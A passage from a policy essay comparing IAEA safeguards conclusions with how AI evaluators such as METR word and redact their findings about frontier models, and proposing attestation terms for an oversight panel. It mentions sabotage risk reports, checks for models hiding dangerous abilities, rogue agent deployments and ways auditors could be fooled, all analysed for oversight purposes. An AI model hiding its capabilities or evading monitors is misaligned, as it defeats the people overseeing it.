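| Declared material remained in peaceful activities | 31 | Comprehensive agreement only |
| Material or sites under safeguards remained in peaceful activities, or left safeguards as agreed | 8 | Narrower agreements with India, Israel, Pakistan and the five recognized nuclear powers |
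| No conclusion | 15 | An outdated agreement |

The International Atomic Energy Agency starts from a negative finding, as an accountant does in a review, but ends with a positive conclusion, that nuclear material "remained in peaceful activities". That conclusion still depends on inspectors having looked and found nothing wrong.

The IAEA stopped issuing a conclusion for the 15 countries because they had signed an old version of the small quantities protocol, not because it suspected them. The protocol simplifies the rules for countries with little or no nuclear material. As the IAEA explained in August 2025, the old version suspends, among other things, their duty to give the agency an initial report on all their material. The agency decided it couldn't reach a credible conclusion on that basis.

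The agency was right to stop reporting that it had found nothing in these countries, because the statement would have been true but worth very little. Withholding it also gives countries a reason to update, and Fiji, Mongolia, Oman and Sierra Leone did so in 2024.

The weak spot in the system is the unfinished evaluations. The EU put their number at 63 for 2025 in its *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), with 75 countries again receiving the broader conclusion. An outsider can't tell whether the agency has doubts about one of the 63 or just hasn't finished evaluating it. Evaluations can take a long time, and Morocco received its first broader conclusion for 2024, more than a decade after its additional protocol came into force.

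### Iran before the bombing

Iran stopped applying its additional protocol in February 2021. The IAEA told its board in June 2026 that it can't give "credible assurance about the absence of undeclared nuclear material and activities" in Iran until the country applies the protocol again (*Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2026).

The IAEA could still reach the conclusion about declared material for Iran. Soldier of the Pen's *IAEA's report for 2024 on safeguards* (2025), a blog post on the public part of the agency's annual report, shows Iran among the countries with a comprehensive agreement but no additional protocol in force. The agency applied safeguards in 190 countries that year and drew a conclusion for all but the 15 with outdated protocols, so Iran must have received one.

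On June 12, 2025, however, the agency's board declared Iran in breach of its obligations and found that the agency was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material. This is compatible with the finding for 2024, which covered material that Iran had declared, because the board was also concerned with material that Iran should have declared at several secret sites.

The board had relied on a long assessment from May 31, which people were already interpreting in opposite ways. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* found clear evidence of violations in it but none of a current illicit program. The *Explanatory Note on the Report of the Director General*, from Iran's Permanent Mission to the UN in Vienna, argued that the lack of any evidence of diversion to military purposes "reaffirms the peaceful nature" of Iran's program. That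 lack of evidence would support Iran's argument more strongly if Iran had let inspectors look everywhere they wanted to.

### A conclusion withheld

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on June 13, 2025, and the United States joined on June 22. The International Atomic Energy Agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In September, Iran and the agency agreed on procedures for resuming inspections, but Iran canceled the deal on November 20.

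On January 29, 2026, the agency warned Iran by letter that, without reports and access, it would be unable to conclude that no declared material had been diverted. Iran replied that the attacks and continuing threats made normal inspections "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Iran therefore knew months ahead that the agency would withhold this conclusion unless it received the reports and access.

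The conclusion then disappeared from the annual report for 2025. The board noted the new wording in its resolution of June 10, 2026, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The agency was "unable to draw a conclusion" about previously declared material that it couldn't verify, including a large amount of highly enriched uranium. This is close to an auditor's disclaimer limited to the part of the accounts the auditor couldn't see.

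In its June report, the agency also said it could not verify whether Iran had stopped enriching uranium, separating plutonium and working on heavy water, or how much uranium and how many centrifuges it had. It estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% on the day the bombing started, of which it had verified 432.9 kg. But it could give no information on the "current size, composition or whereabouts" of the stockpile.

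An old estimate is easily mistaken for a current finding. In November, the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reported that, according to the agency, Iran "maintains" a stockpile of 440.9 kg, but the agency knew only what Iran probably had 17 months earlier.

### How other countries read the change

The United States, Britain, France and Germany blamed Iran. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), they conceded that safety concerns had affected inspections, but pointed out that Iran had hosted inspectors at its Bushehr power plant. This is a fair point, because thirteen of Iran's declared facilities were not hit in the June 2025 strikes, and the agency had access only to Bushehr in the months before the June report. Bomb damage therefore can't explain most of the refusals at those sites. Fear of further attacks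 might explain them, particularly after the United States and Israel bombed Iran again in February 2026.

The board passed the resolution by 21 votes to three, with ten abstentions.

The missing conclusion is less worrying the more likely Iran was to refuse access for reasons other than hiding diverted uranium. An observer might start with a 20% suspicion that a country has diverted uranium, and be sure that a country that had done so would refuse inspections. If perhaps one innocent country in ten would also refuse in peacetime, a refusal would raise the suspicion to 71%. If four innocent countries in five would refuse after being bombed, the suspicion would rise only to 24%. These figures are invented, but the war clearly made Iran's refusal much weaker evidence of guilt, though it didn't make the uranium any easier to find.

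Ukraine also failed to get the broader conclusion for 2025, because the agency couldn't check some of the material Ukraine had declared. The EU attributed this to "conditions outside Ukrainian control" and noted that the agency had found no signs that would raise a proliferation concern. Ukraine kept the conclusion about declared material. Nobody seems to have treated the missing conclusion as a sign of a Ukrainian bomb, since the agency had explained it and readers knew about the war.

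By November, the agency's wording on Iran had become sharper in at least one respect, as it was now "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran had declared the plant the day before the bombing started, and inspectors had planned to visit on the day it began. The agency still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material. The four Western powers accused Iran of "stonewalling" on November 19, Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*.

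Other changes are harder to interpret. In June the agency wrote that its loss of knowledge "needs to be addressed" with the utmost urgency, and in November it wrote that the lack of information "needs to be rectified". The second phrase might be deliberately stronger or just an editor's preference. Unlike people watching a warrant canary, the agency's readers don't have to depend on such details, because the agency also states directly what it can't verify.

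The International Atomic Energy Agency doesn't disclose everything it could. The Institute for Science and International Security (2026) complained that the June report contained much less detail on where the enriched uranium was than the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, had given in interviews. Iran, by contrast, wrote to the agency to stress the need for confidentiality after the United States offered up to $20 million for information on Iran's nuclear program. The annual report isn't automatically public. In the Australian Permanent Mission to the UN in Vienna's *Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), Australia had to ask for the release of the main statement for 2025.

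### Why the inspectors can say more

The tribunals and the inspectors reply differently partly because they protect different things. A surveillance tribunal has to keep the answer itself secret, as does a company with a canary. The IAEA has to hide plant designs and the location of uranium, but it can announce whether a country passed without revealing either. So it would be unfair to expect the tribunals to copy the agency completely.

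The agency's conclusions are still more informative for reasons that have little to do with secrecy. It publishes which agreements and findings each conclusion requires, so a reader who sees "declared material" knows that the agency isn't vouching for undeclared material. The British tribunal also explains what its reply covers, but the same reply covers two very different situations.

The agency also has several possible conclusions. It could withdraw the broader conclusion for Ukraine and keep the narrower one, which suited a country that had done nothing wrong but couldn't show inspectors everything. If the agency could only pass or fail Ukraine, it would have had to exaggerate either way.

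Most importantly, the agency can announce that it didn't see enough. Neither tribunal has a standard reply for that. If an intelligence agency held back a file, the complainant would probably get the same reply as if the judges had read everything. This is a realistic worry, because in 2025 MI5 had to apologize for giving false evidence to the British tribunal and the High Court in a case about one of its agents. A third reply from the British tribunal, such as "we could not complete our review", would reveal little about any one person if the tribunal also used it for ordinary delays and missing records.

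Such a statement can't restore access, though, and the party being overseen may retaliate. *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* (Alvira, 2026) describes how Iran responded to the board's finding and the airstrikes with political attacks on the agency. The agency has reported for more than a year that it can't see Iran's enriched uranium, and its inspectors are still waiting to return.

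## Statements AI evaluators and developers already make under secrecy

Outside evaluators need an AI company's agreement to get in, since no treaty entitles inspectors to enter, and the company can set terms on what they publish. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic since 2023. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR takes no payment for this work, though companies have given it access and tokens (free use of their models), which it also uses for its own research.

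Many of METR's publications open with a note on who could change the text. These notes have become much more informative since 2025, and readers need them to judge how much to trust the findings.

### A checklist with secret answers

In August 2025 METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release. Test scores alone couldn't show that the model was safe, because OpenAI might know something about it that made the scores misleading. METR therefore sent OpenAI an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions for it to confirm. *Progress Report June-August 2025* (METR, 2025) states that the answers increased METR's confidence in the test results.

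OpenAI reviewed the report before publication. Sato, a METR staff member, listed on the forum LessWrong what METR had taken out: details and exact wording of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report it had given OpenAI. Sato added that none of the removals affected METR's conclusions or tone, and that company review was reasonable for a report not meant as robust formal oversight.

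OpenAI privately assured METR about the model, and METR told the public that it had found the assurances helpful. Readers therefore got one negative assurance that relied on another.

Two months later, a similar checklist at Anthropic showed that such answers can be wrong. Anthropic had written a report on the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, meaning harmful actions that the models take on their own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. In the checklist, METR asked Anthropic to confirm, for example, that it had not trained the model to hide dangerous abilities or withheld anything researchers would consider essential. METR published the checklist in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), but could confirm only that Anthropic had completed it.

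METR also asked whether training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, which people read for signs of bad intentions. Anthropic first indicated that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

The checklist alone would have left METR with a mistaken assurance. METR tried to check the answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but it had done only one interview by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, which is mildly reassuring at best.

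Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic reviewed METR's text before publication and changed nothing. METR had an informal understanding that Anthropic was checking for leaks, not approving conclusions. But METR's review had already changed a lot by then. An earlier version raised 17 minor and six significant issues, and the published one raised nine and three, partly because Anthropic had corrected its own report in the meantime. Auditors get clients to fix their accounts in the same way. The corrections are a good outcome, but they keep readers from seeing how bad the first draft was.

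Anthropic also asked METR to judge the passages it had removed from the public version of its own report. METR, which had both versions, found that the cuts were small, that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred, and that the reasons given were fair. It also got Anthropic to describe publicly some of the evidence behind the most important cuts. This is a very good use for a no-problem statement, because someone who has seen the removed text can tell readers whether it matters.

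OpenAI kept tighter formal control. In November 2025, METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk improvement on GPT-5, and began its evaluation with a warning that OpenAI's communications and legal team "required review and approval of this post". METR (2026) used the same words in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol the following June.

### Agreeing with the conclusion but not the argument

METR became more openly critical in 2026. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", though it thought several of the supporting claims were weak. It had seen some minor misbehavior that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed, and suspected there was more. It was also more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

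That last reason is unusual because anyone could check it. Readers have to trust the evaluator for most of the other evidence behind its agreement.

Anthropic revised its report during the review process, as it had in 2025. This time METR published separate reviews of the February 11 and March 3 versions, so readers could see the criticism that prompted the changes. It recommended the first review because that one covered the report as originally submitted. METR had also received five passages missing from the public report.

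In May, METR (2026) went further in a review of Anthropic's case that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but it agreed because its own tests and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field supported the conclusion.

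So METR can embarrass a company that gives it access. It is still unknown whether METR can publish a finding that a model is too dangerous, because in each of these reviews it agreed that the risk was low. An honest evaluator of low-risk models would produce this record, but so would one whose unfavorable reviews were never published.

The May review also shows that "no redactions" can mean little, because a company can leave sensitive evidence out of a document instead of redacting it. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic hadn't asked METR to comment on any specific redactions. But Anthropic's report relied heavily on evidence that it left out, such as the company's internal research tests and the full results of the survey. METR did not review whether leaving this evidence out was appropriate.

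### Four companies and a silent exit

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment that METR ran from February 16 to March 16, 2026. They gave METR access to their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May.

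METR examined "rogue deployments", groups of AI agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly start small ones but couldn't make them hard to shut down, and that this limit would probably weaken within months.

METR's redaction summary includes a negative assurance that, except where the report noted otherwise, there was "no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions".

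No company had the right to approve the public report, which METR called a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. The companies got a courtesy draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. But METR also acknowledged weaknesses in the pilot. It mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it called this judgment subjective. The companies had removed "a number of interesting pieces of color" that supported METR's main claims, and METR hadn't flagged these cuts.

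The redaction summary therefore means that METR thought nothing crucial was missing, though a reader could easily take it to mean that almost nothing was missing. Since the omitted details supported METR's claims, the public version was probably less persuasive than the evidence METR had seen.

Each company could also leave the pilot without public notice (a silent exit) at any time before it approved the release of its information. METR named the four companies that finished, but outsiders cannot tell whether any other company started.

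Letting companies leave silently need not make a clean report less reliable. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 hypothetical companies have a serious problem. Suppose half of the companies with a problem and half of those without one volunteer for an assessment. If the evaluator finds 40 of the 50 problems among the volunteers, and those 40 companies all leave silently, the public sees 460 clean reports, of which ten are wrong. That error rate, 2.2%, is the same as for an overseer who is completely free to speak.

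If the evaluator could publish everything, people would know the names of 40 companies with serious problems. Silent exits deprive the public of those warnings, because people can't distinguish the 40 from the 500 companies that never volunteered. A company with no published assessment then has a 90 in 540 chance of a problem, or 17% instead of 10%, which is hardly enough to make anyone act. A company's right to veto a report has the same effect, provided that the evaluator would never sign a false one.

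Clean reports become less reliable when an evaluator softens its findings to stop a company from leaving. If the evaluator turned 20 of the 40 bad reports into clean ones, 30 of the 480 clean reports (6.3%) would be wrong.

METR admitted to a mild form of this. It wrote that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that this influenced its decision to offer the silent exit and how hard it pushed back on redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out a claim one can't defend is ordinary good practice. But the claims an evaluator can't quite defend may include early signs of a real problem, particularly when the company controls the evidence that would settle the matter.

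A reader commented under METR's post that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. This was probably true in May 2026, when a company could decline to take part and lose very little.

### The terms of October 2026

In September, METR drafted a summary of its evaluation for the release of Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic still reviewed and edited the summary, and METR approved the final text (METR, 2026). METR had relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and one interview. It also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own.

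In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026), Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". It said it couldn't publish all the information relevant to its safety work because some would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. Instead, evaluators would see the information and share evidence and reasoned conclusions. Anthropic also wanted its evaluators to be independent, which meant, among other things, not owning shares in the company.

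The six METR team members had company equipment and desks. Anthropic kept the authority to require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). But it has no veto over publication of the risk analysis, according to 春夏冬's Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026).

The new terms didn't apply to METR's next review, which came out five days later. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explained that they had started before the announcement and had worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report. Without this explanation, many readers would have assumed that six people with staff-level access had checked Anthropic's claims. Anthropic could veto the review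 or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions. METR changed some wording but none of its conclusions.

Two more METR publications followed on November 5, under narrower redaction rights. The table compares the terms of five engagements.

| Engagement | Company's power over the text | What METR reported about removed material |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | OpenAI reviewed it before publication | No effect on conclusions or tone |
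| Claude Opus 4 sabotage review, October 2025 | Anthropic reviewed it under a nondisclosure agreement | Anthropic changed nothing |
| Four-company report, May 2026 | Each could redact its own information or leave silently, but not block the report | Nothing important missing, except where noted |
| Misalignment review, October 20, 2026 | Anthropic could veto it or redact anything | Anthropic redacted nothing |
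| Acceleration assessment, November 5, 2026 | Anthropic could redact any non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the most informative evidence |

Anthropic cut nothing from the October 20 review, even though it had more power over that review than over the November assessment, from which it cut a great deal. This is probably because METR saw less sensitive material for the October review. Those reviewers had read one report, much of which was public, whereas the November team had spent weeks with Anthropic's research data. An evaluator can easily report "no redactions" if the company never showed it anything sensitive.

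### Eleven weeks of access

The November assessment covered how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. This matters because a company whose models help build better models could advance faster than anyone can check its safety work.

METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked on its review of Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews with staff and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Anthropic gave the team scores for unreleased models and could decline individual requests, but METR still got more access than it expected, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

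Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised by a multiple close to 1.3 or 3.

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) opens with a summary of its redactions. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. It reported that it could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster.

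METR added a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. The evidence it couldn't discuss included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

This is much better than an all-clear without details or an unexplained gap, because a reader can tell which parts of the argument are missing and roughly what kind of evidence would fill them. The missing details about bottlenecks are probably the worst loss, because they would help outsiders judge whether the acceleration is likely to continue.

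Readers can partly check the estimate from what remains public. METR published an analysis of Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. Those scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The public evidence therefore supports "faster" quite well but "twice as fast" much less well. For the rest, METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

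Some of the evidence Anthropic left in was weak. In informal Slack polls, employees voting with emoji estimated on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Anthropic was cutting what would help competitors, so whether it cut a fact had little to do with how much that fact proved.

METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were uncertain about it too. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) took METR to be implying that it had a stronger case than the one it was allowed to make. That may be right, but someone who read all of the redacted evidence might be less sure than Mowshowitz expects.

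METR also disclosed that, before METR reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. It also said that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR warned that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions.

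The dropped check resembles a silent exit from one part of the assessment, except that METR announced it. Readers can't tell what the check would have found, but they know that METR's report doesn't cover the question.

The assessment is only limited evidence that METR is free to publish bad news, because Anthropic had been giving much the same news itself. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned in September that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, responded that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other labs how to speed up.

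Others want to see the evidence for themselves. A UK parliamentary committee has asked for the full report, and Mowshowitz urged the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic, a suggestion he credits to the journalist Kelsey Piper. Legislators might be able to read the evidence without publishing it, which would at least let someone else check METR's judgment.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's other November publication gave outsiders a rare chance to compare a company's public statement with the private version. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had acknowledged that AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". News coverage, including Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), repeated the claim.

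The private version was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

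METR was right about this. "Not yet by a factor of 2" is equally true of a speed-up of 1.2 or 1.97, and a reader who knew only that the speed-up was significant and below two might reasonably have guessed 1.5. The wording hides the exact figure, just as "0–249" hides the exact number of secret orders. Grossman's suspicious apple buyers would have made a better estimate, because they would have assumed that a company with a much lower figure would have said so, and concluded that the real one was just under two.

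The August statement may still have been true, even in October. Anthropic was comparing its research with what it would have been without AI, while METR compared the current rate of improvement with an earlier period. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the increase since then. If the rate had doubled, it would have been about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's extra contribution, so AI was multiplying progress by 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7. (The earlier period already included some help from AI, so the full effect would be larger.)

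A true statement can still leave out what matters most for a decision. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, judged from the November assessment and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold, in a passage quoted by Mowshowitz. On November 10, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, but it based this on what it expected from future models.

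Few readers of the August sentence would have expected this three months later. Readers learned about the private wording only because an outsider had read both versions and had the right to describe the difference.

### A joint all-clear on cryptography

On December 5, 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* reported that weaknesses the two companies had found posed no immediate threat to the public. The companies had told the US government about the weaknesses and restricted access to the findings, and they were adding safeguards against people using their models to develop new attacks.

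The case for secrecy is much stronger for an unfixed weakness in encryption than for Anthropic's research data. Publishing the weakness could help criminals exploit it, whereas publishing the details of a research speed-up would mainly help other AI companies.

But the statement is also harder to interpret than METR's. The companies know first-hand what they found, as a canary publisher knows whether a warrant has arrived. Whether the findings threaten the public, however, also depends on what attackers already know, how quickly they could repeat the work, and how long it would take to replace the vulnerable systems. The word "immediate" weakens the claim further, because the claim could be true even if a threat were a year away.

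A joint statement from two companies is also less reassuring than two separate statements, because the companies agreed on one text and both would suffer if people decided their research was dangerous.

The government provides some check, since it knows about the weaknesses and employs its own cryptographers. In early December The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies announced no pause in their statement. The request is consistent with the all-clear, because the agency could worry about future discoveries without considering the last one an emergency. But it does suggest that people who knew more than the public were more worried than the phrase "no immediate threat" implies.

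## Terms on which an AI oversight panel could issue attestations

Anthropic and OpenAI worded their cryptography statement after they knew what they had found. An oversight panel and a company could agree on the wording of an attestation before anyone knows whether it will be embarrassing. The panel's members would need enough access to judge whether the attestation is accurate, and a contract that lets them change the wording when the facts change.

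### Who could sit on the panel

Embedded evaluators would see more than any other outsiders. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), they work inside the company with roughly an employee's access, so they can watch a model during training, follow decisions about it and talk to staff. The consultancy Accenture will supply some of Anthropic's evaluators, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the work over five years.

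These evaluators depend on the company for access. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt Anthropic's models, so a damning report could hurt its sales. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

A board safety committee can ask for almost anything, because the company's staff answer to the board. OpenAI has one that can delay a model's release. But directors owe duties to the organization they run, and they share the blame if a release goes badly, so an all-clear from them would be the company vouching for itself, as it does with a warrant canary.

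Government institutes can combine test results with classified intelligence about attackers, which a nonprofit can't normally see. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. UK AISI has relied mainly on companies' consent for access, and it relies on ministers for its budget.

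Governments also have their own reasons for silence. ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, complained in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of new models on unspecified criteria. If a model's release is delayed, outsiders can't tell whether the model failed a safety test, an official disliked it, or it wasn't ready.

Licensed auditors for AI companies don't exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined OpenAI's proposal for federal AI rules and found that most of what the proposal needs, including organizations able to do the assessments, "has yet to be built". Auditors would depend on fees, and other professions treat 10% or 15% of a firm's income as the point at which it relies too much on one client. There are so few leading AI developers that one could easily provide a larger share of a specialist auditor's income. Brundage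 and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors", modeled on the body that inspects American accounting firms, with the power to examine auditors' work and revoke their credentials.

None of these groups would be convincing alone. Embedded evaluators could do most of the checking, provided that an outside body not chosen by the company could inspect their files. The board committee should read the unredacted report too, since it can order changes, but it shouldn't be the one to reassure the public.

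### Assurance levels, and the canary nobody has proposed

Miles Brundage and colleagues also propose four levels of assurance for AI audits. Their paper came out with the launch of AVERI, a nonprofit that Brundage, OpenAI's former policy chief, founded to promote such audits. The cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Length of the work | Estimated cost | What could still fool the auditors |
|---|---|---|---|
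| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2 (moderate) | Months | $1 million or more | Hidden systems, skilled fraud |
| 3 (high) | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Compromised monitoring tools, collusion |
| 4 (very high) | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Evasion methods nobody has thought of |

The paper's sample conclusions change form as the level rises, as accountants' conclusions do. At level 1, auditors with a few weeks of access would write, "we found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". At level 3, they would write, "compute accounting confirms no undisclosed runs exceeding the agreed threshold". Compute accounting means tracking what a company uses its chips for, so that it can't secretly train another model.

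Brundage and colleagues thought in January 2026 that level 1 was already achievable, and they recommended level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They thought level 3 might be ready by early 2027, and level 4 by late 2027, if large investments began soon. On this scale, METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic seem to fall between levels 1 and 2, because the team interviewed staff and saw internal data but didn't test the unreleased models. Several of the paper's authors work for METR or other organizations that might sell or perform such audits, so they know the work well but also have a stake in it.

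No prominent proposal for AI oversight seems to include a warrant canary. (One paper recommends "canary data", but this means markers placed in test questions to show later whether a developer trained a model on those questions.) The closest idea is "live certification", in which each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and would lapse or drop to a lower grade if one of them changed materially.

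A certificate that is suspended when a stated condition fails would be better than a canary in one way, because readers could learn which condition had failed. But companies update their models constantly, and nobody has agreed on how large a change should trigger a suspension. If every small update triggered one, users would get repeated false alarms, as Riseup's readers did, and would soon ignore suspensions.

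### Three sample attestations

A panel could publish these three statements about a named company every quarter. The dates and numbers are invented.

- Redactions: "The company removed material from our report of October 1. Nothing it removed, or asked us to leave out, changed our conclusions."
- Thresholds: "From July 1 to September 30, we found no model, released or internal, that crossed a threshold in version 4 of the company's safety policy."
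- Access: "In the same period we made 46 written requests for documents, systems and interviews. The company refused none and answered each within ten working days."

| Attestation | What would make it false | What its withdrawal would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Redactions | One cut that altered a conclusion or removed an important reservation | Some missing material matters, but not what it is |
| Thresholds | The panel knew of one model that had crossed | The company probably has a model with a dangerous ability |
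| Access | One refusal or late answer | The company kept something back, but not what or why |

The redaction attestation covers material the company "asked us to leave out" because a company could otherwise avoid redactions by keeping evidence out of the draft. The panel would still be judging its own conclusions. A better test might be whether an informed reader of the full report would reach a different view. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the company publish a summary, the auditor attest that it is fair, and an arbitrator settle disputes about redactions.

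The threshold attestation would be the most useful to the public but also the most awkward for the company, because if the panel withdrew it, rivals and thieves would learn that the company had something worth copying or stealing. If the policy had only a few thresholds, they might also guess which one the model had crossed.

A statement that the panel knows of no model that has crossed a threshold is also the hardest to prove false. Like an accountant's "nothing has come to our attention", it stays true if a model crosses the threshold and the panel misses it, so the panel needs a minimum list of tests it must run first. The threshold may also be vague. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed an early warning threshold, while agreeing that the risk from them was low. If careful readers can disagree like this, the panel needs permission to report that it disagrees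 with the company. The statement also needs to name the version of the policy it refers to, since a company could otherwise keep the statement true by raising the threshold.

The access attestation is the easiest to check, because both sides can keep a log of requests. Withdrawing it reveals nothing about how a model works, so a company would have little excuse for refusing to allow it. But a panel too timid to ask for much could truthfully say it was never refused. METR never asked for Anthropic's unreleased models in its November assessment, so a statement that nobody had refused it those models would have been true but slightly misleading. The panel should therefore list the main kinds of material it didn't ask for.

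The contract would have to permit the access attestation explicitly. METR's description of its confidentiality rules lists "confirming we don't have access to something" among the mistakes staff could easily make, because it reveals information by exclusion. If METR staff denied having access to three companies' new models but refused to answer about a fourth, listeners could infer that METR probably had access to that one. METR also asks its staff not to remark informally that every developer is still far from building a model that could do a certain task. This is a no-problem statement about the whole industry, and once people were used to hearing it, they would notice if it stopped.

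### Three contracts compared

All three attestations are worth little if the company can prevent the panel from dropping them. Suppose that 10% of companies have a serious problem (p), that a panel would find it 60% of the time (d), and that statements never lapse by accident. The panel might have one of these contracts:

- A company veto. The panel's standing all-clear stays up unless the company agrees to change it. The panel still manages to raise the alarm in one case out of five, perhaps by resigning publicly (q = 0.2).
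- Redaction with a right to say so. The company can cut evidence, but the panel can announce that important material is missing. This works in seven cases out of ten (q = 0.7). In the others, the company cuts whatever made the warning convincing, or the panel talks itself into a milder conclusion.
- Guaranteed publication. The panel can always publish what it found (q = 1).

Out of 1,000 companies, 100 have a problem, and the panels find 60 of these under every contract. The results differ between contracts because of what happens after the panels make these findings.

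| Contract | Bad companies that lose the all-clear | Bad companies that keep it | Risk after an all-clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company veto | 12 | 88 | 8.9% |
| Redaction with a right to say so | 42 | 58 | 6.1% |
| Guaranteed publication | 60 | 40 | 4.3% |

The inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them for AI companies, but the comparison between the contracts doesn't depend much on the exact figures. Under the veto, even a panel that found every problem would leave a risk of 8.2%, so a company that gives evaluators excellent access but keeps a veto offers very little.

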